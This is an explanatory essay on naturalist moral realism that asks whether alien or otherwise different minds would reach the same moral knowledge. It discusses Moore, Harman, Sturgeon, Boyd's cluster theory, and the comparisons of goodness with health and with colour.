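# Naturalist moral realism and whether different kinds of minds would reach the same moral knowledge

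## What the claim says and what convergence would mean

Naturalist moral realism is a position in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean, whether any of them are true and how anyone could know. Naturalist moral realists believe that moral facts exist, such as the fact that genocide is wrong. They believe these facts are stance-independent, meaning that no agent's beliefs or attitudes make them true. They also believe they are natural facts, which broadly scientific methods can investigate.

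Aristotelian and Confucian ethics already contain naturalistic elements, but the modern debate dates from 1903, when the philosopher G.E. Moore attacked naturalism in *Principia Ethica*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006, revised 2024), Moore's rejection of the view shaped moral theory for nearly a century. Philosophers began to build new versions in the 1980s, and naturalism is now among the most popular views in metaethics, although its supporters disagree about what "natural" means. They usually define natural facts as those people can learn about through scientific methods, but this leaves it unclear which methods count as scientific. Russ Shafer-Landau, for instance, thinks that natural facts entirely constitute moral facts, yet calls himself a non-naturalist because he thinks people learn moral truths through intuition and by adjusting their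 principles and judgments to fit each other.

Anyone with the means to investigate a natural fact can discover it. Chemists on a distant planet, with different senses and a different history, would presumably find that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen. If moral facts are natural facts too, it is reasonable to expect that the planet's inhabitants would discover the same values as humans, but this does not follow from the definition of naturalism alone. The argument needs further steps, and most of the difficulty lies in them.

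### The rival positions

Other metaethical positions differ from naturalist realism over whether moral facts exist, what they depend on and what kind of facts they are.

- Non-naturalism is the view that moral facts exist independently of attitudes but are neither natural nor supernatural facts.
- Expressivism is the view that people who make moral judgments express attitudes, such as approval, and do not describe facts.
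- Constructivism is the view that moral truths depend on the standpoint of agents who value things, or on a procedure that such agents would follow.
- Relativism is the view that a moral claim is true or false only relative to a culture, a person or some other frame of reference.
- Error theory is the view that moral claims purport to describe stance-independent moral facts and that no such facts exist.

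Agreement between very different minds would not show that naturalism is the correct view on this list, because other views can expect it too. Non-naturalists can expect it if they think that any sufficiently reflective mind has intuitions of the moral truth. Constructivists can expect it among agents who share the relevant standpoint, and expressivists can expect it among creatures with similar attitudes. Naturalists need agreement that arises because different minds have investigated the same natural facts.

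PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, the latest round of a survey of professional philosophers, show that naturalist realism was the most common view but fell well short of a majority. The figures below come from the 1,024 respondents who answered the question on morality, each of whom could endorse more than one view.

| Position | Accept or lean towards | Accept or lean towards this one alone |
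|---|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | 31.64% | 28.13% |
| Non-naturalism | 26.56% | 24.22% |
| Constructivism | 20.80% | 17.68% |
| Expressivism | 10.64% | 8.20% |
| Error theory | 5.27% | 3.91% |

Relativism was not among the options. On the broader question of moral realism versus anti-realism, 62.07% of 1,719 respondents favoured realism. Only 23% of the philosophers in the target group completed the survey, and most respondents work in the analytic tradition, so the results reflect opinion in one part of the profession.

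### Moore's open question and the answer from chemistry

Moore's main argument against naturalism begins with a test for definitions. Suppose someone defines "good" as "pleasant". If the definition is correct, anyone who understands the words and knows that an experience is pleasant already knows that it is good, just as anyone who knows that a man is a bachelor already knows that he is unmarried. But a person can know that an experience is pleasant and still sensibly wonder whether it is good. The question stays open, so "good" does not mean "pleasant". Moore also argued that, on this definition, "pleasure is good" would have the same content as "pleasure is pleasure", yet nobody who says the first means the second. He thought every natural property would fail the test, and he concluded that goodness is not a natural property.

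Moore (1903), in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, applied the test to a subtler definition, that to be good is to be something we desire to desire. When people desire to desire some thing A, they can still ask whether it is good to desire to desire A. If the definition were right, they would be asking whether they desire to desire to desire to desire A, and Moore thought they plainly have nothing so complicated in mind. He allowed that whatever people desire to desire might in fact always be good, but his point was that they understand what it means to doubt this.

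William Frankena objected in 1939 that Moore's argument begs the question, since a convinced hedonist who defines "good" as "pleasant" will not find the question open. Others pointed out that a correct definition can be informative, so people may use a concept competently without seeing everything in it. Moore's defenders reasonably reply that when people accept a good definition, they usually see on reflection that it only spells out what they already meant. W.D. Ross observed that this does not happen with "pleasure is good", even for someone who agrees that only pleasure is good.

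A more damaging objection appeared in the 1970s. Even if Moore was right about meaning, he had not distinguished the concept of goodness from the property of goodness. "Water" and "H2O" express different concepts. People used the word "water" competently for centuries with no notion of hydrogen, and someone who has learnt both terms can still wonder whether water is H2O. Yet water is H2O, which chemists had to discover by experiment because thinking about the word would not have revealed it. Philosophers call this a synthetic property identity, meaning that two terms name the same property but analysing their meanings does not show that they do. If goodness is related to some natural property as water is to H2O, the question "it has this property, but is it good?" will seem open even though the answer is always yes.

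Some naturalists do not look for a second term for goodness. Nicholas Sturgeon argued that goodness may be a natural property for which "goodness" is the only name. If so, the answer to a critic who asks which natural property it is would be "goodness."

Derek Parfit argued that goodness does not resemble water in the right way. The idea of water, he said, has a gap for a discovery to fill. Water is whatever stuff explains the behaviour of lakes and rivers, and that stuff turned out to be H2O. He thought the idea of goodness has no such gap. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a related doubt with Moral Twin Earth, an imagined planet whose people guide their actions by moral words that track a different property from the one ours track.

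Two entries in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy differ on whether Moore's argument still has force. *Moral Naturalism* reports a common verdict that it has none against naturalism unless it is substantially modified, while *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) finds nothing like a consensus. The two assessments are closer than they look. The argument fails as a general inference from different concepts to different properties, with water as the counterexample, but Parfit's doubt survives because it concerns goodness in particular.

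On the chemical model, communities with different kinds of minds do not need a common definition to talk about the same thing, just as two languages do not need one to have words for water. But a mind could also master its moral vocabulary completely and still not know the most important moral truths, since on this model they have to be discovered.

### Four claims about other minds

Discussions of whether distant minds would share human values often run four claims together:

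1. The same moral facts hold for all minds.
2. Different minds can refer to those facts.
3. Different minds would come to believe them.
4. Those beliefs would move them to act.

The claim about facts concerns what is true, whether or not any mind has noticed it. The claims about reference, belief and action concern convergence, in which minds that start out different come to agree. They may agree in what they are talking about, in what they believe or in what motivates them, and an argument for one kind of agreement is not by itself an argument for the others.

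Even the claim about facts is weaker than it sounds, because facts that hold for everyone may require different things of different creatures. Seawater dehydrates humans but sustains sharks, and a biologist from anywhere could establish both facts. Some naturalist theories treat morality similarly. Philippa Foot held that the goodness of a living thing depends on the way of life characteristic of its kind, so a wolf that hunts alone is defective as a wolf. Mark Schroeder holds that a person has a reason to do something if and only if doing it would help satisfy one of that person's desires. Visitors from another planet could learn all such facts about humans and find that they themselves should live by quite different standards, because their kind or their desires are different.

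Facts can hold for minds that cannot refer to them. Ionising radiation damaged living tissue for billions of years before any creature could think about it. Suppose that causing pain is wrong, and imagine a mind that has never felt pain or encountered anything that feels it. Causing pain may be as wrong for this mind as for any other, even though none of its words or thoughts refer to pain.

People can refer to the same thing and still have different or false beliefs about it. People who thought water was an element were referring to H2O but were mistaken about it. Similarly, a slaveholder and an abolitionist can use "wrong" to refer to the same property and disagree about whether slavery has it. Further inquiry might lead them to agree, but it might not if one of them lacks the evidence or has an interest in ignoring it.

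Minds that share a moral belief might still act differently. A doctor and a poisoner can agree on the lethal dose of arsenic and use that knowledge for opposite ends, and philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs can also leave people unmoved. Motivational internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely makes a moral judgment thereby has at least some motivation to act on it. Externalists think a person could make the judgment and have no such motivation. David Hume and R.M. Hare were internalists. Moore remarked that people "hardly ever" think something good without some attitude of will towards it, but he denied that this holds universally. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 41.01% of 1,429 respondents favored internalism and 39.33% favored externalism. In the narrower group of departments that allows comparison with 2009, externalism had overtaken internalism.

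Internalism would not guarantee that different kinds of minds act alike, because the motivation that comes with a moral judgment may be slight and other desires may outweigh it. A mind might also know every natural fact about cruelty, including whichever one is identical with its wrongness, and not care. An externalist can say that this mind knows cruelty is wrong and is unmoved. An internalist has to conclude that it has not judged cruelty to be wrong, which makes the failure to converge one of belief rather than motivation.

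A parallel dispute concerns reasons. Parfit and T.M. Scanlon argued that moral facts are about what matters, and that the kinds of facts scientists study could not be. Some naturalists, including Peter Railton, respond by revising the ordinary idea of morality. They hold that moral facts typically give people reasons but need not always do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds in their defence that strong forces in human society and psychology lead people to care about moral facts, so these facts may be normative enough for all practical purposes. This defence may work for humans, but it gives no assurance that creatures with a different psychology, and a different kind of society or none, would care about moral facts.

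### When agreement is evidence

Shape is a good example of something that different faculties can find. A faculty is any capacity a mind has for gaining information or forming judgments. A sighted person sees that a block is a cube by the light it reflects. Someone in a dark room can feel its edges and corners. A bat gets information about shape from echoes, and so do some blind people, who click their tongues and listen. These perceivers rely on different physical processes and different organs, so if all of them find a cube, by far the best explanation is that there is a cube.

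The example works because the perceivers have independent access to the block. To see how much independence matters, suppose the odds on a yes-or-no question start out even, and each observer answers correctly 80% of the time, whether the true answer is "yes" or "no". A single "yes" raises the odds in favour of "yes" to 4 to 1. Three such answers from observers whose errors are unrelated raise them to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. But if two of the three copy the other, the odds stay at 4 to 1, and adding more copyists doesn't change them.

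Moral agreement often has a common source of this kind. Two societies may have inherited one religion, or two species may have evolved under similar pressures. Whether a common source undermines the agreement as evidence depends partly on what goodness is. David Copp holds that being good is the same as promoting social cooperation. Suppose our ancestors evolved a tendency to approve of cooperation because cooperation helped them. If Copp is right, that tendency is already a response to goodness, and creatures that acquired it separately have each responded to the same thing. If he is wrong, evolution might have produced their agreement whatever the moral truth was. We can't tell from the agreement alone which of these is the case.

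Agreement among independent observers is evidence only if their methods are reliable. In the arithmetic above, an observer who is right only half the time leaves the odds unchanged, and so does a crowd of such observers. Observers can check their perception of shape by comparing sight and touch, which go wrong in different circumstances. For example, a straight stick looks bent in water but feels straight. Moral inquiry has no comparable check that everyone accepts. Naturalists think broadly empirical methods can reveal moral facts, but how they would do so is disputed.

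The observers must also be judging the same thing. Sight and touch both give information about the block's shape, since either lets a perceiver predict, for example, that it will fit a square hole and will not roll down a gentle slope. Different observers' moral words may not share a subject in this way. In 1912 Moore considered the theory that "x is good" only reports the speaker's approval. He objected that, on this theory, a person who calls x good and a person who denies it do not contradict each other, because each reports a different state of mind. If the theory were true, two people who both called x good would not have made a joint discovery about x either, because each would only be reporting their own approval.

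Disagreement needs the same scrutiny as agreement. It counts against a common moral truth only to the extent that the minds in question had some way of reaching that truth, used suitable methods and were talking about the same thing. The fact that fingers cannot detect colour, for example, does not show that tomatoes are colourless.

Very different kinds of evidence bear on the four claims. Comparisons with health and colour bear on what sort of natural property goodness could be and whether a mind would need particular faculties to detect it. Thought experiments about communities that use "good" differently test the claim about reference, and survey experiments record how ordinary people judge moral disagreement with distant minds. Research on moral perception, people who lack some faculty, and the introspection of pleasure and pain concerns how a mind might reach moral knowledge. Human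 societies and other species come closest to a natural experiment, though they share much of their history. For minds that reason far better than these, we have only arguments about where ideal reasoning would lead.

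## The comparison with health and biological kinds

If broadly empirical methods can reveal moral facts, those facts should affect what people observe. In *Ethics and observation*, Gilbert Harman (1977) doubted that they do. He asked readers to imagine turning a corner and seeing young hoodlums pour gasoline on a cat and set it alight. Anyone would see that this was wrong without having to work it out, but they might see it because of the moral sensibility they grew up with rather than because the act is wrong.

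Harman thought all observation depends on background beliefs, since nobody could see children burning a cat without knowing something about children, cats and fire. His objection was therefore not that the onlooker's judgment depends on a moral outlook. He contrasted the onlooker with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, and thinks, "There goes a proton." It is reasonable to explain this thought by supposing that a proton caused the trail. If the physicist's training and expectations explained the thought equally well without a proton, the thought would not be evidence of one. According to Harman, the same is true of the onlooker's judgment, because we can explain it by supposing that the children burned the cat and that the onlooker has certain moral principles, without also supposing that burning the cat was wrong.

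Harman considered a case in which children burn a cat precisely because doing so is wrong. He replied that their belief that it is wrong would explain the act, whether or not the belief is true. He also thought ethics compares badly with mathematics. Nobody perceives the number 12, but scientists use mathematics to explain their observations, which gives mathematics indirect support. They never seem to need a moral principle to explain what they observe.

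Suppose a visitor from another planet sees the cat and also judges the act to be wrong. If Harman is right, this agreement is evidence that the visitor's sensibility resembles ours, but not evidence about wrongness. When chemists on two planets agree about water, their agreement is evidence about water, because water has acted on the instruments of both.

### Sturgeon's reply

Nicholas Sturgeon, one of the naturalists known as the Cornell realists, replied to Harman in 1985 that moral facts explain both what people do and what others believe about them. Most of us believe that Hitler was morally depraved. Sturgeon found it plausible that we believe this partly because Hitler was depraved, since his depravity led him to do the things on which we base our belief.

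Sturgeon supported this with a test, which MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) reproduces in its teaching notes. If an assumption is completely irrelevant to the explanation of a fact, the fact would still have been true even if the assumption had been false. Sturgeon argues that we would not have thought Hitler depraved if he had not been, because he would not then have ordered the exterminations. The test gives a similar result for the cat, as Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) explains. Sturgeon thinks the act is wrong because it is gratuitously cruel, so if it had not been wrong, it would not have been gratuitously cruel. Perhaps the children would have been petting the cat, and nobody would have judged that wrong.

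Someone on Harman's side will imagine the alternative differently, keeping the gasoline, the flames and the children's motives and removing only the wrongness. The onlooker would then make the same judgment. But if the wrongness of the act consists in its cruelty, nobody can remove the wrongness and keep the cruelty, just as nobody can remove the water from a glass and leave the H2O. The two sides get different results because they already disagree about how moral facts relate to other facts.

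Sturgeon's test also assumes that there are moral facts in order to work out what they would explain, so it cannot persuade someone who doubts that they exist. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. They could have said that a candle would not have burned if it had contained no phlogiston, but this would not have shown that phlogiston exists. Sturgeon replied that physics has the same limitation. If current particle physics were entirely mistaken, a physicist with the same training would still look at the trail and think, "There goes a proton." Physicists rely on their theory to decide what would have happened without the proton, and Sturgeon thought moral observers were entitled to rely on theirs.

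Harman objected in 1986 that one fact can depend on another in this way without the other explaining it. Suppose a red-hot poker scorches a carpet. If the poker had not been glowing, it would not have scorched the carpet, but the heat did the damage, not the glow. In *Cornell Realism, Explanation, and Natural Properties*, Oliveira and Perrine describe how Sturgeon strengthened his account in response by adding that moral facts have causal powers, which they inherit from the natural facts that make them up. He compared them to pain, which can make a runner stop even though nothing is happening in the runner beyond physical events.

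### Are moral explanations dispensable?

Even if moral facts have causal powers, we may not need to mention them when we explain events. A historian can explain Hitler's orders by his hatred of Jews, his beliefs about race and his indifference to suffering. It is unclear what the historian would add by saying that Hitler was also depraved.

The Cornell realists reply that moral terms pick out patterns that more detailed descriptions miss. We can predict that a runner in pain will stop because we have seen many other people in pain, even though nervous systems differ and we may never have observed anyone in exactly her physical state. Similarly, someone who knows that a person is depraved can predict how that person will behave in a new situation. David Brink argued that racial oppression in South Africa explained the country's unrest better than a list of its particular laws and economic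 conditions did, because somewhat different but still oppressive laws would also have led to unrest.

Brink's example is more persuasive than Sturgeon's. Oppression tends to provoke resistance whatever form it takes, so knowing that a society is oppressive helps an observer predict what will happen there. "Depraved" covers people as different as a swindler and a mass murderer, so it allows only vague predictions. A critic can also use narrower words, such as "ruthless", that allow better predictions without settling whether ruthlessness is wrong. "Good" is more general still, and Michael Rubin has argued that it is doubtful whether classifying things as good supports predictions in the way the Cornell realists need.

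A moral explanation can also be useful without supporting realism. Sinclair argues that expressivists can accept explanations such as "Hitler ordered the Holocaust because he was morally depraved". He treats them as what Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit call programme explanations, in which a general property ensures that some more specific cause is present. For example, a sealed flask cracks when particular water molecules hit the glass, but we can also say that it cracked because the water was boiling, since boiling made it almost certain that some molecules would crack it. Sinclair concludes that moral explanations cannot settle the dispute between expressivists and their rivals.

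### Boyd's cluster of human goods

Sturgeon's reply would be stronger if naturalists could say what kind of natural property goodness is. Richard Boyd (1988), in *How to be a Moral Realist*, proposed that it is a homeostatic property cluster, a group of properties that tend to occur together because underlying mechanisms keep them together. "Homeostasis" is the biologists' word for the way a body keeps its temperature and other conditions steady. Boyd gave a long list of conditions for such clusters, and these are the main ones:

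1. The properties occur together in many cases.
2. This is not a coincidence. Some of the properties promote others, or underlying mechanisms maintain them, or both.
3. The properties have important effects when they occur together.
4. People have to find out which properties and mechanisms define the kind, because the meaning of the word does not tell them.
5. Some things have only part of the cluster, and for some of these there may be no fact about whether they belong to the kind.

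Boyd's standard example is a biological species. Tigers tend to share stripes, sharp teeth, a certain digestive system and a habit of hunting alone. Interbreeding helps keep these features together, because it spreads the same genes through the population. No single feature is essential, so a white tiger with three legs is still a tiger. When one species gradually splits into two, some intermediate animals will not clearly belong to either. Boyd thought that drawing a sharp line between the two species would obscure the gradual variation on which evolution depends.

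Boyd applied the same structure to goodness. He used the term "human goods" for whatever meets people's important needs. Besides their bodily and medical needs, people have psychological and social ones, which he thought probably include love and friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, intellectual and artistic expression, and physical recreation. The goods support each other when people have them in moderation. For instance, a person with friends has help when she is ill, and her health lets her keep up her friendships. Boyd meant the cluster to be social, so meeting one person's needs tends to help meet other people's.

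The mechanisms that hold these goods together probably include mutual respect, democracy, egalitarian social relations, customs and rules of courtesy, and easy access to education and information. On Boyd's theory, an action, policy or character trait is good to the extent that it tends to provide these goods or strengthen the mechanisms that unite them. He compared moral practice to designing a car, where economy, performance and comfort can conflict. A good engineer balances them, and a technical advance can allow more of all three.

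Boyd's theory also directly answers Harman. Boyd held that observation plays the same part in moral reasoning as it does in science. If goodness consists in the satisfaction of needs, people can observe it as they observe other facts about human beings, including through introspection and sympathy. They also learn from what Boyd called naturally occurring social experiments. He thought nobody could have understood how democracy helps to sustain human goods until the first limited democracies existed, and that people could see how peculiar slavery was only after learning from those democracies.

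Background theory guides these observations, as it does in science. A chemist trusts an instrument because of a theory about how it works, and a better theory leads to better instruments. In the moral case, a visitor to a plantation who believes that the slaves are naturally content may take their silence for contentment, while a visitor who knows how the owner punishes complaints will recognise it as fear. A false theory can therefore distort the observations that should correct it. Boyd accepted this and concluded that inquiry progresses only if it starts close enough to the truth. Seventeenth-century chemists were wrong about almost everything, but they were right that the properties of substances depend on those of tiny stable particles, and their successors could build on that.

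Boyd thought moral inquiry had a better start than chemistry. Early chemists made a lucky guess about particles, whereas evolution makes it unsurprising that humans can recognise many of their own and each other's needs. He thought many people had wrongly believed that morality consists of divine laws, but that this mistake need not have undermined their other moral beliefs. Similarly, biologists before Darwin learned a great deal of anatomy while believing that God had designed every organ.

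Creatures on another planet would lack this favourable start, because their evolution would not have selected for the ability to recognise human needs. They would have to study us as zoologists study an unfamiliar animal. They could presumably succeed, since human needs and their effects are observable, but they might begin with worse theories than ours and take much longer.

### Does goodness belong in science?

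Oliveira and Perrine accept for the sake of argument that moral explanations are legitimate and useful, but deny that this makes moral properties natural. They think scientific explanations give us a special reason to believe in the things they mention, and that usefulness is only a small part of that reason. Scientists have also checked each other's explanations, repeated the experiments and rejected competing accounts. They aim at precision and consistency, even if the result takes decades and few people can understand it. People who use moral explanations in ordinary life have other aims, and would complain if an explanation were too technical for an average adult to follow.

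Oliveira and Perrine argue that naturalists should believe in pain because it appears in biology and psychology. Pain might otherwise seem to be a counterexample, because it also appears in ordinary explanations and nobody wants to deny that it exists. Health would pass the same test of appearing in a science, because medical researchers study it, but goodness might not.

Oliveira and Perrine describe two features that natural properties typically have and moral properties seem to lack. First, empirical discoveries change our understanding of natural properties, as the work of Lavoisier and Priestley changed the understanding of combustion. Oliveira and Perrine find no such discovery behind the campaigns against slavery, for civil rights or against industrial farming. Second, hypotheses about natural properties lead to new experiments, but it is hard to think of an experiment that would test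 John Rawls's theory of justice. They don't claim that every natural property must have these features, so their argument only makes it less likely that goodness is a natural property.

A Cornell realist can dispute the history. Boyd's example of democracy and slavery is meant to show that experience changed moral beliefs. A more recent case involves professional scientists. In 2021 the British government extended a bill on animal sentience to octopuses, crabs and lobsters, after researchers at the London School of Economics reviewed the evidence that these animals can suffer. But legislators already assumed that suffering matters, and learned from the research only which animals can suffer. If all the links between science and ethics are like this, science helps people apply their moral principles without testing them. Boyd needs cases in which experience changed people's view of what is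 good in itself. Perhaps people discovered the value of political freedom by living with it, but an opponent can say that they simply came to want it.

### What the comparison with health can establish

Health is the Cornell realists' favourite model for goodness. Rosy cheeks and a spring in the step are signs of health, but healthy people have no single look, since a feverish person may have rosy cheeks and a healthy person may be pale. We recognise health through its causes and effects. Food and water promote it, disease damages it, and it usually leads to energy and a long life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes goodness in the same way, with pleasure and honesty contributing to it, pain and dishonesty detracting from it, and human flourishing or political peace typically following from it. An observer can therefore look for goodness through its usual causes and effects,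 as a doctor does for health.

Boyd added that medical theory can settle some doubtful cases of health, often in unexpected ways, but that others remain vague however much anyone knows. There may be no answer to whether a man with mild asthma is healthier than a man with a bad knee. Boyd expected some moral questions to have no answer for the same reason.

Paul Bloomfield begins his version of the comparison with the difference between life and death, which hardly anyone doubts is real and independent of opinion. An organism's health is closely tied to its survival, so it would be strange to accept that life is real but deny that health is. Bloomfield argues that moral goodness is real in the same way that health is.

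Health is a natural property with no characteristic look, short definition or sharp boundary, so the lack of these features is no reason to doubt that goodness is a natural property too. But the comparison doesn't show that it is one. Luck has no characteristic look either, and nobody expects doctors or physicists to discover what makes some people luckier than others. To show that goodness resembles health in the ways that matter, naturalists need evidence that human goods support one another. Boyd acknowledged that his defence of moral realism rests on optimistic empirical claims, and he aimed only to make the view plausible.

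Boyd also described how those claims could turn out false. Human nature might allow two or more stable ways of life, each unavoidably neglecting some important goods. For instance, one might protect people's control over their own lives but leave many of them lonely, while another might give everyone a close community but little independence. Each society would teach its children to feel most strongly the needs it satisfies best, and no future reform could combine the advantages of both. He conceded that moral realism, as ordinarily understood, would then be false. Members of each society could still make discoveries about their own way of life, but there would be no single cluster for them all to discover.

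The comparison is also weak because the effects of goodness are harder to identify than those of health. Researchers can count how long people live without first deciding what is good, but "flourishing" is itself an evaluative word, and a peaceful country may be a well-run tyranny. An observer therefore needs some moral beliefs to tell which effects are signs of goodness. The Cornell realists reply that scientists also need background beliefs to interpret their evidence, and that theory and background beliefs both gain support when they fit each other and the observations. This reply is reasonable as long as observations can force people to revise their beliefs. But two communities that start with different ideas of flourishing may each find that everything they observe fits their own idea.

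Judgments of health may depend partly on values. In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association stopped classifying homosexuality as a disorder. Some philosophers of medicine would say that psychiatrists corrected a factual mistake about how people function, while others would say they gave up a prejudice about how people should live. If judgments of health partly express values, comparing goodness to health does little to show that goodness is a matter of empirical fact.

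### Would an alien's good be the same property?

Creatures from another planet could be healthy even if they had no blood or lungs and died at temperatures we find comfortable. Philosophers count health as multiply realisable, meaning that very different physical arrangements can constitute it, so "healthy" would apply to these creatures in the same sense as it applies to us. If goodness is also multiply realisable, their lives and societies could be good in the same sense as ours.

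Boyd, however, built his cluster from human needs. Intelligent creatures that met only to mate and found any other company distressing would not need friendship, and a policy that brought them together would harm them. If goodness is the satisfaction of human needs in particular, then the satisfaction of these creatures' needs would be a different property, even if they had a word for it that we would translate as "good".

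On this narrow reading, only human needs count, so burning Harman's cat is bad only because of its effects on people, such as making the children more callous. Most people think it is bad mainly because of what happens to the cat. One way to avoid this result is to define goodness more broadly, as the satisfaction of the mutually supporting needs of any creatures that have them. Friendship would then be part of the good for humans and solitude part of the good for the imagined aliens, and both would be instances of one property.

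An animal on another planet that looked and behaved exactly like a tiger would not be a tiger, at least for biologists who define a species by its ancestry and interbreeding. In an addendum to his essay, Boyd said that the cluster that defines goodness resembles a species in that it has a history and can change over time while remaining the same cluster. This suggests that an alien cluster with a separate history would be a different property. Health, Boyd's other favourite example, suggests the opposite. Boyd also expected there to be no fact of the matter in many imaginary cases, and the alien cluster may be one of them.

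His own conditions suggest a way to decide whether a single property covers humans and aliens. Kinds are useful because people can learn about some members and apply what they have learned to others. If there are many true generalisations about how the needs of intelligent creatures support each other, whatever those needs are, there is a good case for a single property. If we can learn nothing about creatures that prefer to be alone from facts about friendship and democracy, there are probably two properties. No one can settle this yet, because nobody has met any intelligent aliens.

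If two communities use "good" for different properties, realism about each property could still be true. The philosopher Sharon Street argues that other communities' evaluative words could have picked out other properties, and that no independent standard would determine whose sense of "good" is better. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) endorses Timothy Williamson's reply that both communities may still be stating mind-independent truths. But this would disappoint someone who hoped that distant minds would discover the same values, since each community would have discovered something different.

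A single property would not guarantee agreement about what to do. A tapeworm can be healthy at the expense of the person it lives in. A doctor and a parasitologist can agree completely about the health of both, but those facts don't determine which one they should save. Similarly, humans and aliens might agree about what is good for each species and still fight over a planet that only one of them can use. Moral goodness is supposed to settle such conflicts, so a theory of it must specify how much each creature's needs count, and the comparison with health does not help with that.

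Boyd wrote that there could be nonhuman thinkers who understood the natural facts about moral goodness and were "entirely indifferent to them in choosing how to act". Humans usually learn how others are faring through sympathy, which also makes them care, so people who don't care tend to be bad at noticing how others are faring. But this link between knowledge and concern is a fact about human psychology. Other thinkers might instead rely on a powerful theory of the human mind, as Boyd suspected some con artists do, and reach accurate moral beliefs that don't motivate them.

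### Goodness relative to a form of life

Neo-Aristotelian naturalists, who develop Aristotle's idea that a good person is one who lives well as a human being, expect goodness to vary from one kind of creature to another. They start from the grammar of the word "good". Peter Geach argued in 1956 that it works like "large". A brown mouse is a brown animal, but a large mouse is not a large animal, because "large" here means large for a mouse. Similarly, a good tennis player who is also a father may not be a good father, so we have to know what kind of thing something is to know what makes it good.

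Michael Thompson described the facts that set these standards. Biologists make statements such as "oak trees have deep, sturdy roots" and "humans have 32 teeth". These describe how a kind of living thing characteristically lives. They are not averages, since most adults have fewer than 32 teeth. An oak with shallow roots is defective by the standard they set, and Philippa Foot thought that a vicious person is defective in the same sense.

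Rosalind Hursthouse added that human life aims at four ends: staying alive, having offspring, enjoying what members of the species typically enjoy while avoiding pain, and keeping the group working well. Other animals have some or all of these ends and pursue them in their own ways, as penguins and lions do when they breed. Humans characteristically pursue them through reason.

For the imagined creatures that avoid company, solitude might be a virtue and wanting friends a defect, even if they agreed with Foot about what makes a good human. So neo-Aristotelians can expect distant minds to agree about moral facts without expecting them to share a way of life. Boyd's theory has this result only if the creatures' good falls under a separate property or takes a very different form.

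Critics object that a species' characteristic way of life may be bad. Humans characteristically fight ideological wars, damage their environment and care mainly about a small circle of family and friends. Neo-Aristotelians usually answer that these habits are unreasonable, and that a flourishing human lives by practical wisdom, the ability to reason well about what to do. This answer makes goodness harder to investigate empirically. A zoologist can observe how humans live, but deciding which of their habits are reasonable looks like a moral judgment. If a good human is one who reasons well, and reasoning well means choosing what is good, the account is circular.

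John McDowell raised a related difficulty in his 1995 essay *Two Sorts of Naturalism*. Wolves need to hunt in packs. Suppose one wolf acquires reason. It can now consider alternatives to what wolves naturally do, such as resting while the others hunt and then taking a share of the meat, so it can ask why it should hunt with the pack. Telling it that wolves need to cooperate would not answer its question. Just as the fact that humans have 32 teeth does not imply that a particular human has 32, the fact that wolves need to cooperate does not imply that this wolf needs to, especially if the pack will succeed without it.

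The wolf can be right about all the biological facts, agree that it is a defective wolf, and still ask why it should mind. McDowell still believed that there are reasons to be virtuous. He thought that a good upbringing enables people to recognise these reasons, but that they cannot derive them from a scientific description of their species. He did not think that human nature, in the sense that matters to ethics, was a subject for scientific investigation.

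Foot and Hursthouse can reply that a rational wolf no longer has an ordinary wolf's form of life. Reason is now part of its nature, so a good rational wolf acts on good reasons, and fairness to the pack may be one of them. But they have to explain what makes fairness a good reason for this wolf. If they say that wolves live in packs, the wolf can repeat its question. If they say that any rational creature should be fair to those whose work it benefits from, the wolf has an answer, which would also apply to humans and to intelligent creatures elsewhere. This argument would be close to Kant's, since he based ethics on reason and not on the human form of life. The facts about packs would matter only in working out what fairness requires of a wolf.

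## The comparison with colour

An animal can be healthy even if no one observes it or cares about it. Colour seems more closely tied to perceivers, and some moral realists think goodness resembles colour more than it resembles health. The choice between these models affects whether very different minds could reach the same moral knowledge. Any competent investigator can find out that an animal is healthy, but a creature without eyes may miss something about the colours of a sunset, however good its instruments are.

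### Primary and secondary qualities

John Locke drew the standard distinction between primary and secondary qualities in the seventeenth century. A primary quality, such as shape or motion, belongs to an object however anyone perceives it, so a square tile would be square even in a universe without minds. A secondary quality, such as colour, taste or smell, is a power to produce a certain experience in perceivers. If colour is a secondary quality, a red tile is one that would look red to certain perceivers in certain conditions.

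People can still be wrong about secondary qualities. A red tile is still red in a dark cupboard, where nobody sees it as red, and a white tile looks red under a red lamp. *Seeing Color, Seeing Emotion, Seeing Moral Value* explains that McDowell and his fellow philosopher David Wiggins compare values to colours largely for this reason. Colours depend on human subjectivity in general, but not on what one person experiences on one occasion.

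The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* illustrates the distinction with Plato's *Euthyphro*. Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious acts and no others. Socrates thinks the gods love these acts because they are pious, while Euthyphro thinks the acts are pious because the gods love them. Similarly, careful observers judge a tile to be square because it is square, but perhaps the tile is red because careful observers would judge it to be red. Philosophers call a property of the second sort response-dependent, a term Mark Johnston introduced in 1989. Such a property consists at least partly in a disposition to produce, or to merit, a certain response in certain perceivers.

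Byrne and Hilbert, in *Are Colors Secondary Qualities?*, argue that this view of colour owes much of its appeal to a mistaken picture of perception. Some opponents of the view identify a colour with a physical property of a surface, such as the proportion of light the surface reflects at each wavelength. If they are right, colour is a poor model for anyone who wants values to depend on human responses.

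### From Hutcheson to McDowell

In 1725 Francis Hutcheson argued that humans have a moral sense, which leads them to approve of benevolence without calculating how it benefits them. David Hume made the comparison with colour explicit in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), likening vice and virtue to sounds, colours, heat and cold, which the scientific philosophers of his day located in the mind and not in objects. Hume thought that someone who examines a murder will find motives, passions and actions, but not the vice until he notices his own feeling of disapproval.

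The error theorist J.L. Mackie agreed that people experience values as features of the world, but thought they were mistaken. His best-known reason, in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), is the argument from queerness. An objective value would be a fact that called for action, so that merely recognising it would give a person a motive to pursue it. No other fact seems to motivate people in this way. A person can know the mass of the moon, for example, without being inclined to do anything about it. Mackie added that people would need a special faculty to detect such facts, unlike their ordinary ways of finding things out.

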